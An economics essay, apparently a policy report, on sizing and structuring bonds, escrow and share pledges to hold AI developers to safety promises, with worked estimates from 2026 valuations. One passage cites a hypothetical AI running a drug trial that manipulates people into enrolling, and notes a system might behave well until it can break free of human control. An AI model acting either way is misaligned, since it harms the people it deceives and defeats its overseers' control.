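A trust fund can still fall short. The formula covers removing radioactive material, but not storing spent fuel or demolishing uncontaminated buildings, and separate insurance covers accident liability. The fund's investments can also lose value. After the stock market fell in 2008, the commission had to ask a number of owners how they would make up projected shortfalls.

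An AI developer could build up a stake in the same way, by paying part of its revenue into a trust each year, so that the stake grew with the business. But a reactor owner will need the money for decommissioning anyway, so the trust mainly changes when it pays. An AI developer that keeps its promise has no such bill and would want its money back, so the trust would need a clear date or condition for returning it.

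### Construction bonds and the surety's judgment

The Miller Act of 1935 requires contractors on larger federal building projects to provide a performance bond, normally for the full contract price. A surety may have to pay if it misjudges a contractor, so it will want to see the contractor's accounts, other projects and past work before issuing the bond. The contractor can't take the job unless a surety agrees to back it.

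When a contractor defaults, the surety may fund the contractor to finish the work, bring in a replacement, or pay the government up to the limit of the bond. It then seeks repayment from the contractor, and often from the contractor's owners, who may have had to pledge their personal assets. A contractor therefore has more reason to avoid default than if it had bought insurance. The government must declare a default before the surety has to act, and the surety may dispute it.

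The vetting is probably the most useful part of this model for AI. A surety with money at risk would want to examine a developer's testing and security before guaranteeing its promise, and if the surety refused, outsiders would learn something the developer might prefer to keep quiet. But construction sureties can learn from many thousands of completed and failed projects, and releases of dangerous AI models have no comparable history. A surety might therefore judge the developer's finances, which it understands, and give little attention to the developer's safety work.

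### Whether bonding changes behavior

Forfeiture figures can show whether a bond covered the bill, but not what operators would have done without one. The best evidence on that question comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas. A small driller can cause more damage than it can pay for, and bankruptcy protects it from paying the rest. A 2001 Texas law required drillers to buy private cover for damages beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. Insurers based their premiums on a company's ability to pay environmental costs and its history of safe operation, so a careless company could expect to pay more.

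Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effect using the state's administrative records. If small drillers had been taking risks because bankruptcy limited their losses, the requirement should have changed their behavior more than that of large drillers. The requirement substantially improved small firms' environmental outcomes and reduced their production. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost drilling, whose costs to society may have exceeded its benefits, also declined.

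This is good evidence that making companies secure their obligations can reduce harm, partly by changing which companies do the work. Both effects might be different in AI. The improvement Boomhower found came from firms with few assets to lose, whereas the leading AI developers are large. A bond requirement could also shift business towards the richest developers. The larger Texas drillers had better safety records, but it is far from clear that the richest AI developers are the safest. Texas insurers could also price the risk from long experience, while an insurer of frontier AI would have much less experience to draw on.

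### What an AI bond could borrow

The lesson that transfers best to AI is that regulators have the most power over a company before they let it begin, and very little once it is in trouble. A developer should therefore post a bond before it trains or releases the model the bond covers. If the bond needs to grow, it should rise automatically with something easy to observe, such as revenue, because a regulator that has to ask for more may ask too late.

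Mine inspection would be harder to copy for AI. In Tennessee, a federal inspector could see that an operator had left a slope too steep, and the regulator asked for another $272,000 to cover fixing it. A skipped safety test leaves no such visible evidence, so an inspector would need access to the developer's records and staff to find it.

Open-ended promises are also hard to guarantee with a bond. The Interstate Mining Compact Commission, which represents state regulators, told GAO that surety bonds suit short, well-defined obligations that are highly likely to end in the bond's release. Some states therefore use trust funds to pay for treating polluted water indefinitely. A promise never to release an unsafe model has no end date either. A developer could make it easier to guarantee by posting a separate bond for each model and getting the money back when it retires the model or an independent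 evaluator clears it.

Mining bonds are a poor guide to how large an AI developer's bond should be. A mining regulator can use the cost of repair to estimate both how much money it may need and how much the operator would save by leaving the site unrepaired. A developer that releases an unsafe model gains sales and perhaps a lead over its rivals, rather than savings on repairs, and the harm could be many times larger than that gain or zero. A bond based on expected damage might therefore be far too small to deter the release or far larger than necessary, so someone would have to estimate the developer's gain directly.

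A coal bond is also useful after it fails to deter, because the money can still restore the land. It may come late, though. In West Virginia, the median wait before work began on a forfeited site was 67 months. Money from a developer's bond might compensate some victims, but it couldn't recall a model whose weights other people had copied. The bond could prevent that harm only by deterring the developer, and it won't deter developers who expect the regulator to hesitate as West Virginia's did with ERP.

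## How much a developer gains by breaking a safety promise

Developers don't publish what they would gain by breaking a safety promise, so anyone deciding how large a bond should be has to estimate it from outside. The estimate depends heavily on how much the company is worth and how fast it is growing, and those figures have changed a good deal since October 2026.

### What the developers are worth

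Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It priced its shares at $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That made the company worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. It spent $18.8 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The revenue and spending figures come from the company's IPO prospectus.

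OpenAI is still private, and most of its public figures come from unnamed sources. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times on December 1, reports that the company was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. It has also postponed its stock market listing until the first half of 2027. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion before share-based pay. OpenAI's operating costs, excluding share-based pay, were therefore about $21 billion for the quarter, and the computing costs it charged against revenue were at most that much.

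The developer xAI belongs to SpaceX, which was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price in June, according to The Tech Portal. That figure includes rockets and satellites, so it doesn't show what the AI business alone is worth. SpaceX is spending heavily on AI. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) mentions a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, a rival, which expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). xAI could therefore gain a lot of money by breaking a safety promise and still barely change SpaceX's value.

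### What goes into the gain

The simplest gain from breaking a promise is revenue from releasing a model sooner. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at $11.56 billion, and third-quarter revenue was $5.4 billion higher. If a new model had caused all of that growth, delaying the model by three months would have cost the company $5.4 billion in sales. The lost profit would probably have been smaller, because serving customers costs money and some of them would have bought later anyway.

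The gain from breach (G) should exclude Anthropic's spending commitments, because the company owes this money whether or not it keeps its safety promises. These commitments come to about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. They matter if a pause would leave the company unable to pay, because breaking the promise might then save the whole business.

A developer can also save money by cutting safeguards, such as testing, security and the filters that block dangerous requests. If, for illustration, these took up 2% of Anthropic's computing budget, dropping them would save about $500 million a year at the spending rate of the first nine months of 2026. The freed capacity might be worth more than that to the company, which spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing power at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Even so, the savings look small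 beside the other gains.

Investors value a developer on the profits they expect over many years, so a few months' delay can cost shareholders far more than a few months' sales if the company also loses its lead. But the valuation already includes the gains from earlier sales and from spending less on safeguards, so adding those gains to it would count the same money twice.

The company gets cash from a higher valuation only when it sells shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its offering. A 5% lower share price would have reduced that by about $4 billion, while shareholders as a whole would have lost about $75 billion on paper. For managers who care about the value of the shares, the larger figure is the right one to compare with a forfeit, because the same shareholders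 would bear both losses.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, and said that the company's improved finances strengthened its resolve. A company with plenty of cash does have less need to release a model early to pay its bills, but its owners also have more to lose if the share price falls.

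The value of not falling behind a rival is the hardest part of the gain to estimate and could be the largest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. If its managers believe this, a promise that delayed that work could threaten most of the company's value. Prospectuses tend to emphasize what might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the claim may overstate what the managers expect.

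A bad quarter at Anthropic gives some evidence of what a milder setback costs. Mowshowitz thinks the company's models had slipped in practical quality relative to its rivals' before its growth slowed in the third quarter. Using prediction markets, he estimates that news of the quarter's revenue lowered the company's value by only about 4%, because investors already knew it was having trouble. This is one estimate for one company's quarter, but it makes a 5% loss from a delayed model seem plausible.

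A 5% loss would be very hard to confirm from market prices, because valuations can change by far more than that in a week. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer is worth $965 billion and breaking a promise protects 5% of that value. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), a software engineer's blog post, gives $965 billion as Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. The 5% is hypothetical.

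G = 5% × $965 billion = about $48 billion

The forfeit (F), multiplied by the collection probability (p), has to match whatever part of G the developer's other losses (R) don't cover. If p is one half and R is zero, then

F = $48 billion ÷ 0.5 = about $97 billion

The table varies the percentage and the chance of collection. Its first row is a low case that excludes valuation and counts only the $5.4 billion in extra revenue from releasing a model three months earlier.

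| What the breach protects | G | F if p = 0.9 | F if p = 0.5 | F if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of extra revenue | $5.4 billion | $6 billion | $11 billion | $54 billion |
| 1% of $965 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion | $19 billion | $97 billion |
| 5% of $965 billion | $48 billion | $54 billion | $97 billion | $483 billion |
| 20% of $965 billion | $193 billion | $214 billion | $386 billion | $1.9 trillion |

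Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a developer in the 5% case would gain $75 billion by breaking its promise, and a bond with an even chance of being collected would have to be $150 billion to offset that gain.

The required bond runs from $6 billion to almost $2 trillion, so the table is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for giving a single answer. A promise that protects 1% of the company's value needs as large a bond at a 10% chance of collection as a promise that protects 5% needs at a 50% chance. In the bottom right corner, the bond is twice what the whole company is worth, so the developer could not post a large enough bond to protect that kind of promise if outsiders would struggle to detect or prove a breach.

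The reputational loss R is unlikely to be zero. If the developer also expected to lose $10 billion because customers or staff no longer trusted it, the bond in the main example could be $20 billion smaller, because the developer expects to pay only half of whatever it posts.

### How statutory fines compare

The European Union's AI Act allows providers of general-purpose AI models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth quarter merely matches its third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and its maximum fine about $1.5 billion. According to Exame, OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion for 2026, which implies a maximum fine of about $1.05 billion.

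These sums are large but much smaller than the gains in the table. A developer with an even chance of paying a $1.5 billion fine expects to lose $750 million, about a seventh of the gain in the low case. The fine might still change a close decision, especially if the company also worried about its reputation.

The fine also lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue, because the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. A fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 would have been based on its 2025 revenue, which was $2.5 billion in the first nine months, less than a thirteenth of its revenue in the same months of 2026.

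California's maximum penalty of $1 million is smaller still. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

### When a company outgrows its bond

A bond that is large enough when the developer posts it may later become too small. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises this difficulty for American promises to other nations and calls it the power shift problem. A penalty that would restrain the country today must still restrain it later, when AI may have given it far more power and wealth. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that looks very large now could look trivial by then.

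The penalty must exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking its promise. Otherwise that government could pretend to be restrained, agree to the penalty, wait until it had the advantage and then break its promise.

Companies already face a version of this problem. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in September 2023, when it first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and $380 billion in February 2026, when it gave up the unconditional promise. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a $400 million bond would have been enough in 2023, but by February 2026 the company would have needed to post $38 billion. The original bond would by then have equaled only about 0.1% of the company's value. These dates don't prove that the rising valuation caused the change, according to the blog, but a fixed bond would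 have done very little to deter it.

A country with an overwhelming military advantage might answer to nobody, but courts and the government can still make a company pay. This keeps the probability of paying, p, from collapsing, at least as long as the government remains stronger than the company, but it doesn't ensure that the penalty, F, is large enough.

An obvious remedy is a stake that grows with the developer. Tying a bond to revenue, as suggested earlier, would help, but revenue can grow later than the gain from breaking the promise. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027, three times its figure for 2026, and investors are already pricing in growth that a revenue-based bond would not yet reflect. A pledge of shares would work better because its value rises as soon as the company's does.

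To see how large the pledge must be, let g be the proportion by which breaking the promise raises the company's value, and let s be the proportion of its shares at stake. After a breach the company is worth 1 + g times as much, but its owners expect to lose a fraction ps of it. If there are no other losses, breaking the promise doesn't pay when

ps ≥ g / (1 + g)

If a breach would raise the company's value by 5% and p is one half, the owners have to pledge about 9.5% of the shares. The percentage is the same whether the company is worth $4 billion or $1.5 trillion, so a pledge of shares remains sufficient through ordinary growth, even when that growth is very fast.

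A pledge of shares works less well when breaking the promise would raise the company's value in a single large jump. If the value would double and the pledge had a 50% chance of being collected, the owners would have to pledge every share. If the value would more than double, even that would not be enough. If collection were certain, half the shares would be enough for a doubling, but few owners would agree to stake half of a trillion-dollar company. The power shift problem therefore remains for the decision that worries people most, which is whether to hold back a model that could put one developer far ahead of everyone else.

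### Small weakenings

Developers gain much less from most changes to a safety framework than from releasing a model worth tens of billions of dollars. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval, for example, it saved some staff time and computing power. Suppose skipping one round of tests saves a developer $20 million. If the developer had a 50% chance of forfeiting its bond for skipping them, and nothing else to lose, a $40 million bond would be enough to deter it.

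Short delays are also fairly cheap. In the low case, three months of waiting cost $5.4 billion, or about $415 million a week. A bond of about $830 million could hold a developer to a promise not to cut the final week of testing, and that is less than the maximum European fine calculated above.

A modest bond could therefore help enforce routine duties, such as finishing tests on time, publishing the results and giving outside evaluators access. These duties also produce the records needed to prove a more serious breach to an adjudicator, so a small bond could raise the chance of collecting on a much larger one.

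A small edit to a safety promise can be worth a lot later. Suppose a developer replaces a demanding test with an easier one when no model is close to failing either. The change saves it $20 million now. But if there is a 10% chance that the easier test will later let it release a model and avoid a $48 billion loss, the edit is worth about $4.8 billion, and a $40 million bond won't stop it. The forfeit for weakening a clause should therefore depend on which releases the clause could block, even if the change looks like routine maintenance at the time.

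## Limits on what can be taken from a developer

A company can't lose more than it has, so a penalty larger than its assets deters it no more than a penalty equal to them. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. This cap on losses severely limits attempts to make a developer pay for a catastrophe, but it is less of a problem for a bond that the developer forfeits if it breaks a promise.

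### Why limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000. They will also be reluctant to buy full insurance, because 70% of the premium would cover damages they could not have paid without insurance.

The same reasoning applies to companies. Let x be what a company spends on care, a(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises

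x + a(x)h

If the company's assets, y, are smaller than h, and it cares only about its expected wealth, it minimises

x + a(x)y

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and a company can choose among three levels of care. The figures are invented, and the costs are in billions of dollars.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected total, counting all the harm | Expected total for a company with $20 billion | Expected total for a company with $5 billion |
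|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.2 | 1% | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Thorough | 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Thorough care is best for society. The company with $20 billion chooses moderate care, which makes an accident five times as likely. The company with $5 billion takes no care at all, because even moderate care would cost it more than it saves. A company would choose thorough care only if it had more than $62.5 billion.

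Companies with too few assets also take on projects they should avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million. Shavell (2005) considers requiring companies to hold minimum assets. If the minimum matched the possible harm, companies would have the right incentives, but in the example it would also exclude every company with less than $100 billion, however careful.

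These results assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that took due care pays nothing, so companies have more to gain from taking care. In the example, if the law required thorough care, a company with just over $50 billion would choose it.

Money a company spends on care is no longer available to pay victims, which makes care cheaper for a company that may go bankrupt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this effect matters less when accidents are unlikely, as catastrophes presumably are.

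### Limited liability, subsidiaries and rescues

A company's owners may be much richer than the company. Under limited liability, they can lose what they paid for their shares, but people the company has harmed can't normally claim the owners' other property.

A company can also put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary, which is legally a separate company. Courts make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts only in unusual cases. If a developer had a thinly funded subsidiary release its riskiest model, a promise signed by the subsidiary alone wouldn't put the parent's money at risk. The parent should therefore post or guarantee any safety bond.

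A company that expects the government to rescue it has even less to lose from an accident. Suppose the company with $20 billion thinks there is a 75% chance that taxpayers would pay its share of the damages. It then expects an accident to cost it only $5 billion, so it takes no care.

Trout argues that a rescue would require both a catastrophe big enough to force an emergency response and an industry that the government considers too important to lose. He thinks AI increasingly meets the second condition. The help could come as cheap loans or government contracts instead of a bailout. His brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that the companies involved received quite limited help of this kind, although they did rely on the government's emergency services.

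According to Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI, The 'Bailout,' and The Likely Path Forward*, OpenAI's finance chief asked for a federal guarantee of the company's loans and then walked the request back, and the White House gave a definite "no". This refusal came in good times, so it is weak evidence of what the government would do in a crisis. But public anger after an AI disaster might push the government to punish the industry, which would make a rescue less likely.

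### Catastrophes and developers' assets

Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no single AI company is likely to be able to cover losses on the scale of Covid-19 or Hurricane Katrina. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage.

A developer may now be able to pay for a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents on June 30, 2026, and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments. On paper, it could have paid for Katrina and had almost $7 billion left. But Covid-19 cost more than ten times what the whole company was worth when it listed.

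Trout, who works for an AI insurer, asked in 2025 whether developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. He was confident that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. He thought many startups would plausibly go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money if the liability didn't frighten investors away. xAI looked safer to him, partly because Elon Musk backed it. However, limited liability would normally prevent victims from claiming Musk's own fortune.

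A developer's ability to cover a liability can change quickly. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $20.28 billion at the end of 2025, so a $20 billion liability would have taken almost all of it. Six months later, the same liability would have taken about 15%.

Trout concluded that limited assets were not the main reason developers would take too little care. Shavell's model leaves out future profits and everything that managers value besides money. Trout doubts that Musk or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of a major accident. This is only an appeal to intuition, but it is plausible because the accident might never happen. Musk and Altman might react differently to losing $80 billion on the day they released a model.

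### Charging rivals, or charging for near misses

Friedman proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe, other developers should pay the rest. He takes the idea from the state associations that cover claims when an insurer fails. A formula using inputs such as computing power and AI revenue would set each developer's share, with riskier developers owing more. Developers would then have a reason to monitor one another and share safety tools.

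A developer might take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He admits that this could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, or let less careful people acquire its technology.

Since 1975, American nuclear reactor operators have had to contribute when a major accident at anyone's plant causes losses beyond that plant's own insurance. But Trout points out that they didn't create a mutual insurer or an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers may be just as slow to act on costs they might never have to pay.

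The pooled money could also fall short. At the valuations given earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are together worth about $4.5 trillion. Alphabet and Meta would add trillions more, but an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of all these companies at once.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes charging developers while they can still pay. If an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Those responsible would pay for the injuries and for the risk that such a system would do something far worse.

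This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there were ten. If insurers can cover $20 billion, addressing a catastrophe as costly as Covid-19 would require 800 near misses for each such catastrophe. That seems a lot to count on, especially since, as Weil notes, a system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to break free of human control.

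### Bonds for harm and bonds for breach

A bond large enough to pay for a catastrophe would exceed the developer's assets. To deter a developer from breaking a promise, though, a bond only has to exceed what the developer would gain by breaking it, which may be a tiny fraction of the harm.

In the example, the company with $20 billion saves just $340 million in expected costs by taking moderate instead of thorough care. If it promises thorough care and posts a bond that it loses for doing less, a bond of about $680 million is enough, given a 50% chance of collection. This is 3.4% of the company's assets and less than 1% of the harm. Even the company with $5 billion could afford the roughly $1 billion bond it would need.

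The bond has much the same advantage as a negligence rule, because the company avoids the whole penalty by doing what it promised. But somebody has to decide in advance what thorough care means. A company that must pay for any harm has a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of yet, while a company bound by a promise only has to do what it promised. Weil makes a similar criticism of rules that penalise developers only for falling short of best practice, since the best known practice may not be good enough. A bond against breach is therefore a poor substitute for liability, even if it enforces the promise perfectly.

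### How much cash developers have

A developer may still struggle to fund a bond against breach, because a high valuation isn't cash.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) found that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves than Anthropic among non-bank companies at the end of June. According to DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026), Anthropic's operations brought in about $2.6 billion in cash in the third quarter. Mowshowitz argues that investors should treat the company's convertible notes as already converted into shares, so this debt is unlikely to drain its cash. Its computing contracts are a much bigger burden, with $69.8 billion due within a year, more than half of what it held in June. Understanding AI warns that the company could struggle to pay for later commitments if its revenue stops growing quickly.

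OpenAI can afford to lose less. Fakti's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter. Its debts are harder to judge without published accounts. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, and $40 billion more in 2027.

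The table compares each company's reserves with the bond it would need if breaking a promise protected 1% or 5% of its value and the chance of collecting the bond were 50%. It uses valuations of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.7 billion (June) | Over $100 billion (September) |
| Bond if the breach protects 1% | $30 billion | $25 billion |
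| Bond if the breach protects 5% | $150 billion | $125 billion |

Both companies could fund the smaller bond of $25 billion, though that is more than seven months of OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2027. Anthropic could probably fund the larger one only with money from its stock market listing, and OpenAI would need to raise more money. Either company could easily fund the bonds of $40 million and $830 million suggested earlier for routine duties.

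Cash forecasts are a poor basis for deciding how much a developer can afford to lock up. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) shows that in early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It later raised the figure to $17 billion and then to $25 billion, and this year's spending has since exceeded that too. A developer that posted a bond based on the first forecast might now badly want its money back, and the escrow agreement would have to prevent it from withdrawing the money.

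Longer forecasts show how much OpenAI depends on investors. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says the company was on track to exhaust by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March. Investors might refuse to provide more if much of their money would sit in escrow. They might also welcome a bond that made a ruinous accident less likely, but nobody has tested this with a frontier developer.

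### When a developer expects to fail

A startup may worry more about falling behind than about a rare accident. Trout argues that a startup that stops growing could lose its investors and have to close or sell itself, so its managers feel pressure to survive as well as to win. A bond has much less effect on owners who expect to lose everything anyway.

Suppose a developer will be worth $100 billion if it survives and nothing if it fails. Its chance of surviving is 20% if it keeps its promise and 60% if it doesn't. The expected gain from breaking the promise is $40 billion, and if there is a 50% chance that the bond will be collected, the usual formula gives a bond of $80 billion.

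But if the company fails, its creditors take whatever remains of the bond, so the owners benefit from it only if the company survives. If they keep the promise, they have a 20% chance of $180 billion, which is worth $36 billion. If they break it, they have a 60% chance of owning a $100 billion company that gets back $40 billion of its bond on average. That chance is worth $84 billion, so they break the promise.

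A larger bond increases the incentive to break the promise, because each extra dollar adds 20 cents to the value of keeping it and 30 cents to the value of breaking it. Raising the chance of collection to 90% would help, but the bond would then have to be about $286 billion, almost three times what the surviving company would be worth.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looks close to failure while it has around $100 billion or more in hand. The problem is more serious for weaker developers, and it could spread to others if funding for AI became scarce.

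### Collateral in bankruptcy

Money posted in advance is safer than a claim against the developer later, because a developer that hasn't paid can bargain by threatening bankruptcy. For example, Wyoming's regulator settled for a claim worth about 15% of the coal company Alpha's self-bond, which was the company's own promise to pay for mine cleanup.

Collateral doesn't remove the risk completely. When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, most efforts to collect from it must stop. A creditor with collateral keeps its priority, but usually needs the court's permission to seize the property. The court can often undo a pledge of collateral for an existing debt if the company made the pledge while insolvent and within 90 days before filing.

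A bond against breach could also lose its collateral if the developer is liquidated. In a liquidation, the US Bankruptcy Code ranks penalties and forfeitures behind ordinary debts unless they compensate for actual financial losses. The trustee, who gathers the company's assets for its creditors, can also cancel a lien that secures such a penalty. A bond sized to offset the developer's gain isn't meant to compensate anyone, so the creditors would have a good argument for taking the collateral. Weil's punitive damages would also rank behind ordinary debts.

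The danger is greatest for property that the developer pledges but still owns. It would be safer to put cash in escrow and leave the developer only a right to get it back if it keeps its promise. Its creditors could then generally claim that right but not the cash. The developer should still pay while it is financially healthy, because a court can reverse some transfers that an insolvent company made in the previous two years if it received too little in return.

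A letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay, offers similar protection. The bank pays from its own funds, so the developer's bankruptcy usually doesn't stop the payment. Because the bank would then have to recover the money from the developer, it would probably demand collateral before issuing the letter.

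## What a developer could pledge, and how much each form could carry

Cash that an independent party already holds is the stake most likely to survive a developer's bankruptcy, but it is the most expensive to keep in place. Other stakes cost less each year because the developer keeps the use of its money or property, but they are harder to collect or depend on a guarantor who may not want so much risk.

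### Cash in escrow

The developer pays a sum to an escrow agent, usually a bank, under a contract that states who gets the money and when. The agent invests it in something safe, such as government bills. If the developer breaks its promise, its shareholders bear the loss.

The annual cost is the gap between what the company's investors expect to earn and what the deposit earns. Take the $97 billion bond from the earlier worked estimate and suppose, purely for illustration, that the developer's cost of capital is 15% and the deposit pays 4%. Then

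(15% − 4%) × $97 billion = about $10.7 billion a year

After a little over nine years, holding the bond would have cost the developer more than the amount of the bond itself. On the same assumptions, the $830 million bond for a final week of testing would cost about $91 million a year to hold, and the $40 million bond for a routine round of tests would cost about $4.4 million a year.

The 15% is probably too high for a developer that already has the cash. Government bills earn about the same whoever holds the account, and investors don't expect 15% from that part of the business. The developer does give up the freedom to spend the money in an emergency or on something more profitable. Anthropic, which has plenty of cash, might therefore face a much lower cost than a developer that had to sell shares to fund the bond.

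BP set up one of the largest corporate escrow funds after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill. It agreed to pay in $20 billion, about a fifth of $97 billion, over about three and a half years, and pledged income from some of its Gulf of Mexico oil fields as security. BP did this after the spill, under pressure from the White House, to meet claims it would have owed anyway, so the fund is weak evidence that a board would post as much before anything had gone wrong.

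*Demonstrating Restraint* describes several problems with escrow for governments, and most of its reasoning also applies to companies. If the escrow agent returns the money on a fixed date, or when AI reaches some level of ability, an aggressive government can wait for repayment and then break its promise. A developer could likewise wait until its bond expired to release a dangerous model. The paper suggests returning the money only well after the country has acquired powerful AI, which would at least give others time to adapt.

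But a long wait for the bond's return weakens the deterrent. On the illustrative figures above, the right to get $97 billion back with interest in five years is worth about $59 billion to the developer today. If the wait is ten years, the right is worth about $35 billion. The developer would lose only this present value by breaking its promise now, so a later return date requires a bigger bond. A series of shorter bonds, one for each model, would lessen this problem.

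The sum may also be too small to matter compared with the prize, which is the power shift problem again. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests increasing the escrow as the economy grows, or pledging things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. A company has nothing closely equivalent to these artifacts, but pledging shares would serve much the same purpose.

A powerful state might try to take its stake back by force. To prevent this, the escrow holder could destroy the stake on noticing a breach, so the state would have to strike its adversary and the escrow at the same time. A company is more likely to sue the escrow agent or lobby for a law that releases the money.

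### Surety bonds

As with construction bonds, the surety would recover whatever it paid from the developer, so the developer should bear the loss unless it is insolvent.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for individual jobs done by AI agents, such as trading with a customer's money. An underwriter agrees to reimburse the customer if the job goes wrong, and may require the agent's provider to post collateral towards the reimbursement. The underwriter could learn from many similar jobs, which a surety for a frontier developer couldn't do.

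Construction bonds give a rough idea of the price. Their premiums can range from 0.5% to 3% of the contract amount, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Importance Of Surety Bonds* (2019). If a surety charged those rates annually, a $97 billion bond would cost between $485 million and $2.9 billion a year. But a surety would very likely demand collateral for such an unfamiliar risk. If it required the full amount in cash, the developer would pay the premium on top of the whole cost of an escrow.

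The larger problem is finding anyone to write the bond. The Surety & Fidelity Association of America, a trade body, puts the industry's exposure in 2020 at about $690 billion, so a $97 billion bond would equal 14% of that and rest on one company. Sureties have paid just over $28 billion in losses since 1998. A single forfeiture would cost them more than three times that unless they recovered the money. Covering it would take about 12 years of the industry's premiums, which Carrier Management (2024) puts at more than $8 billion a year.

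When a bond protects the federal government, the Treasury doesn't let an insurer carry more than 10 percent of its capital and surplus (roughly, its assets minus its liabilities) on that bond by itself (Federal Register, 2022). In July 2024, the Treasury's *List of Certified Companies* gave National Indemnity, part of Berkshire Hathaway, an exceptionally high limit of $21.9 billion. Nationwide Mutual had a limit of $1.8 billion, and many insurers had less than $100 million. Liberty Mutual, which describes itself as the largest American surety, reports a limit of $2.6 billion, and Chubb had $2.1 billion across its companies in August 2025.

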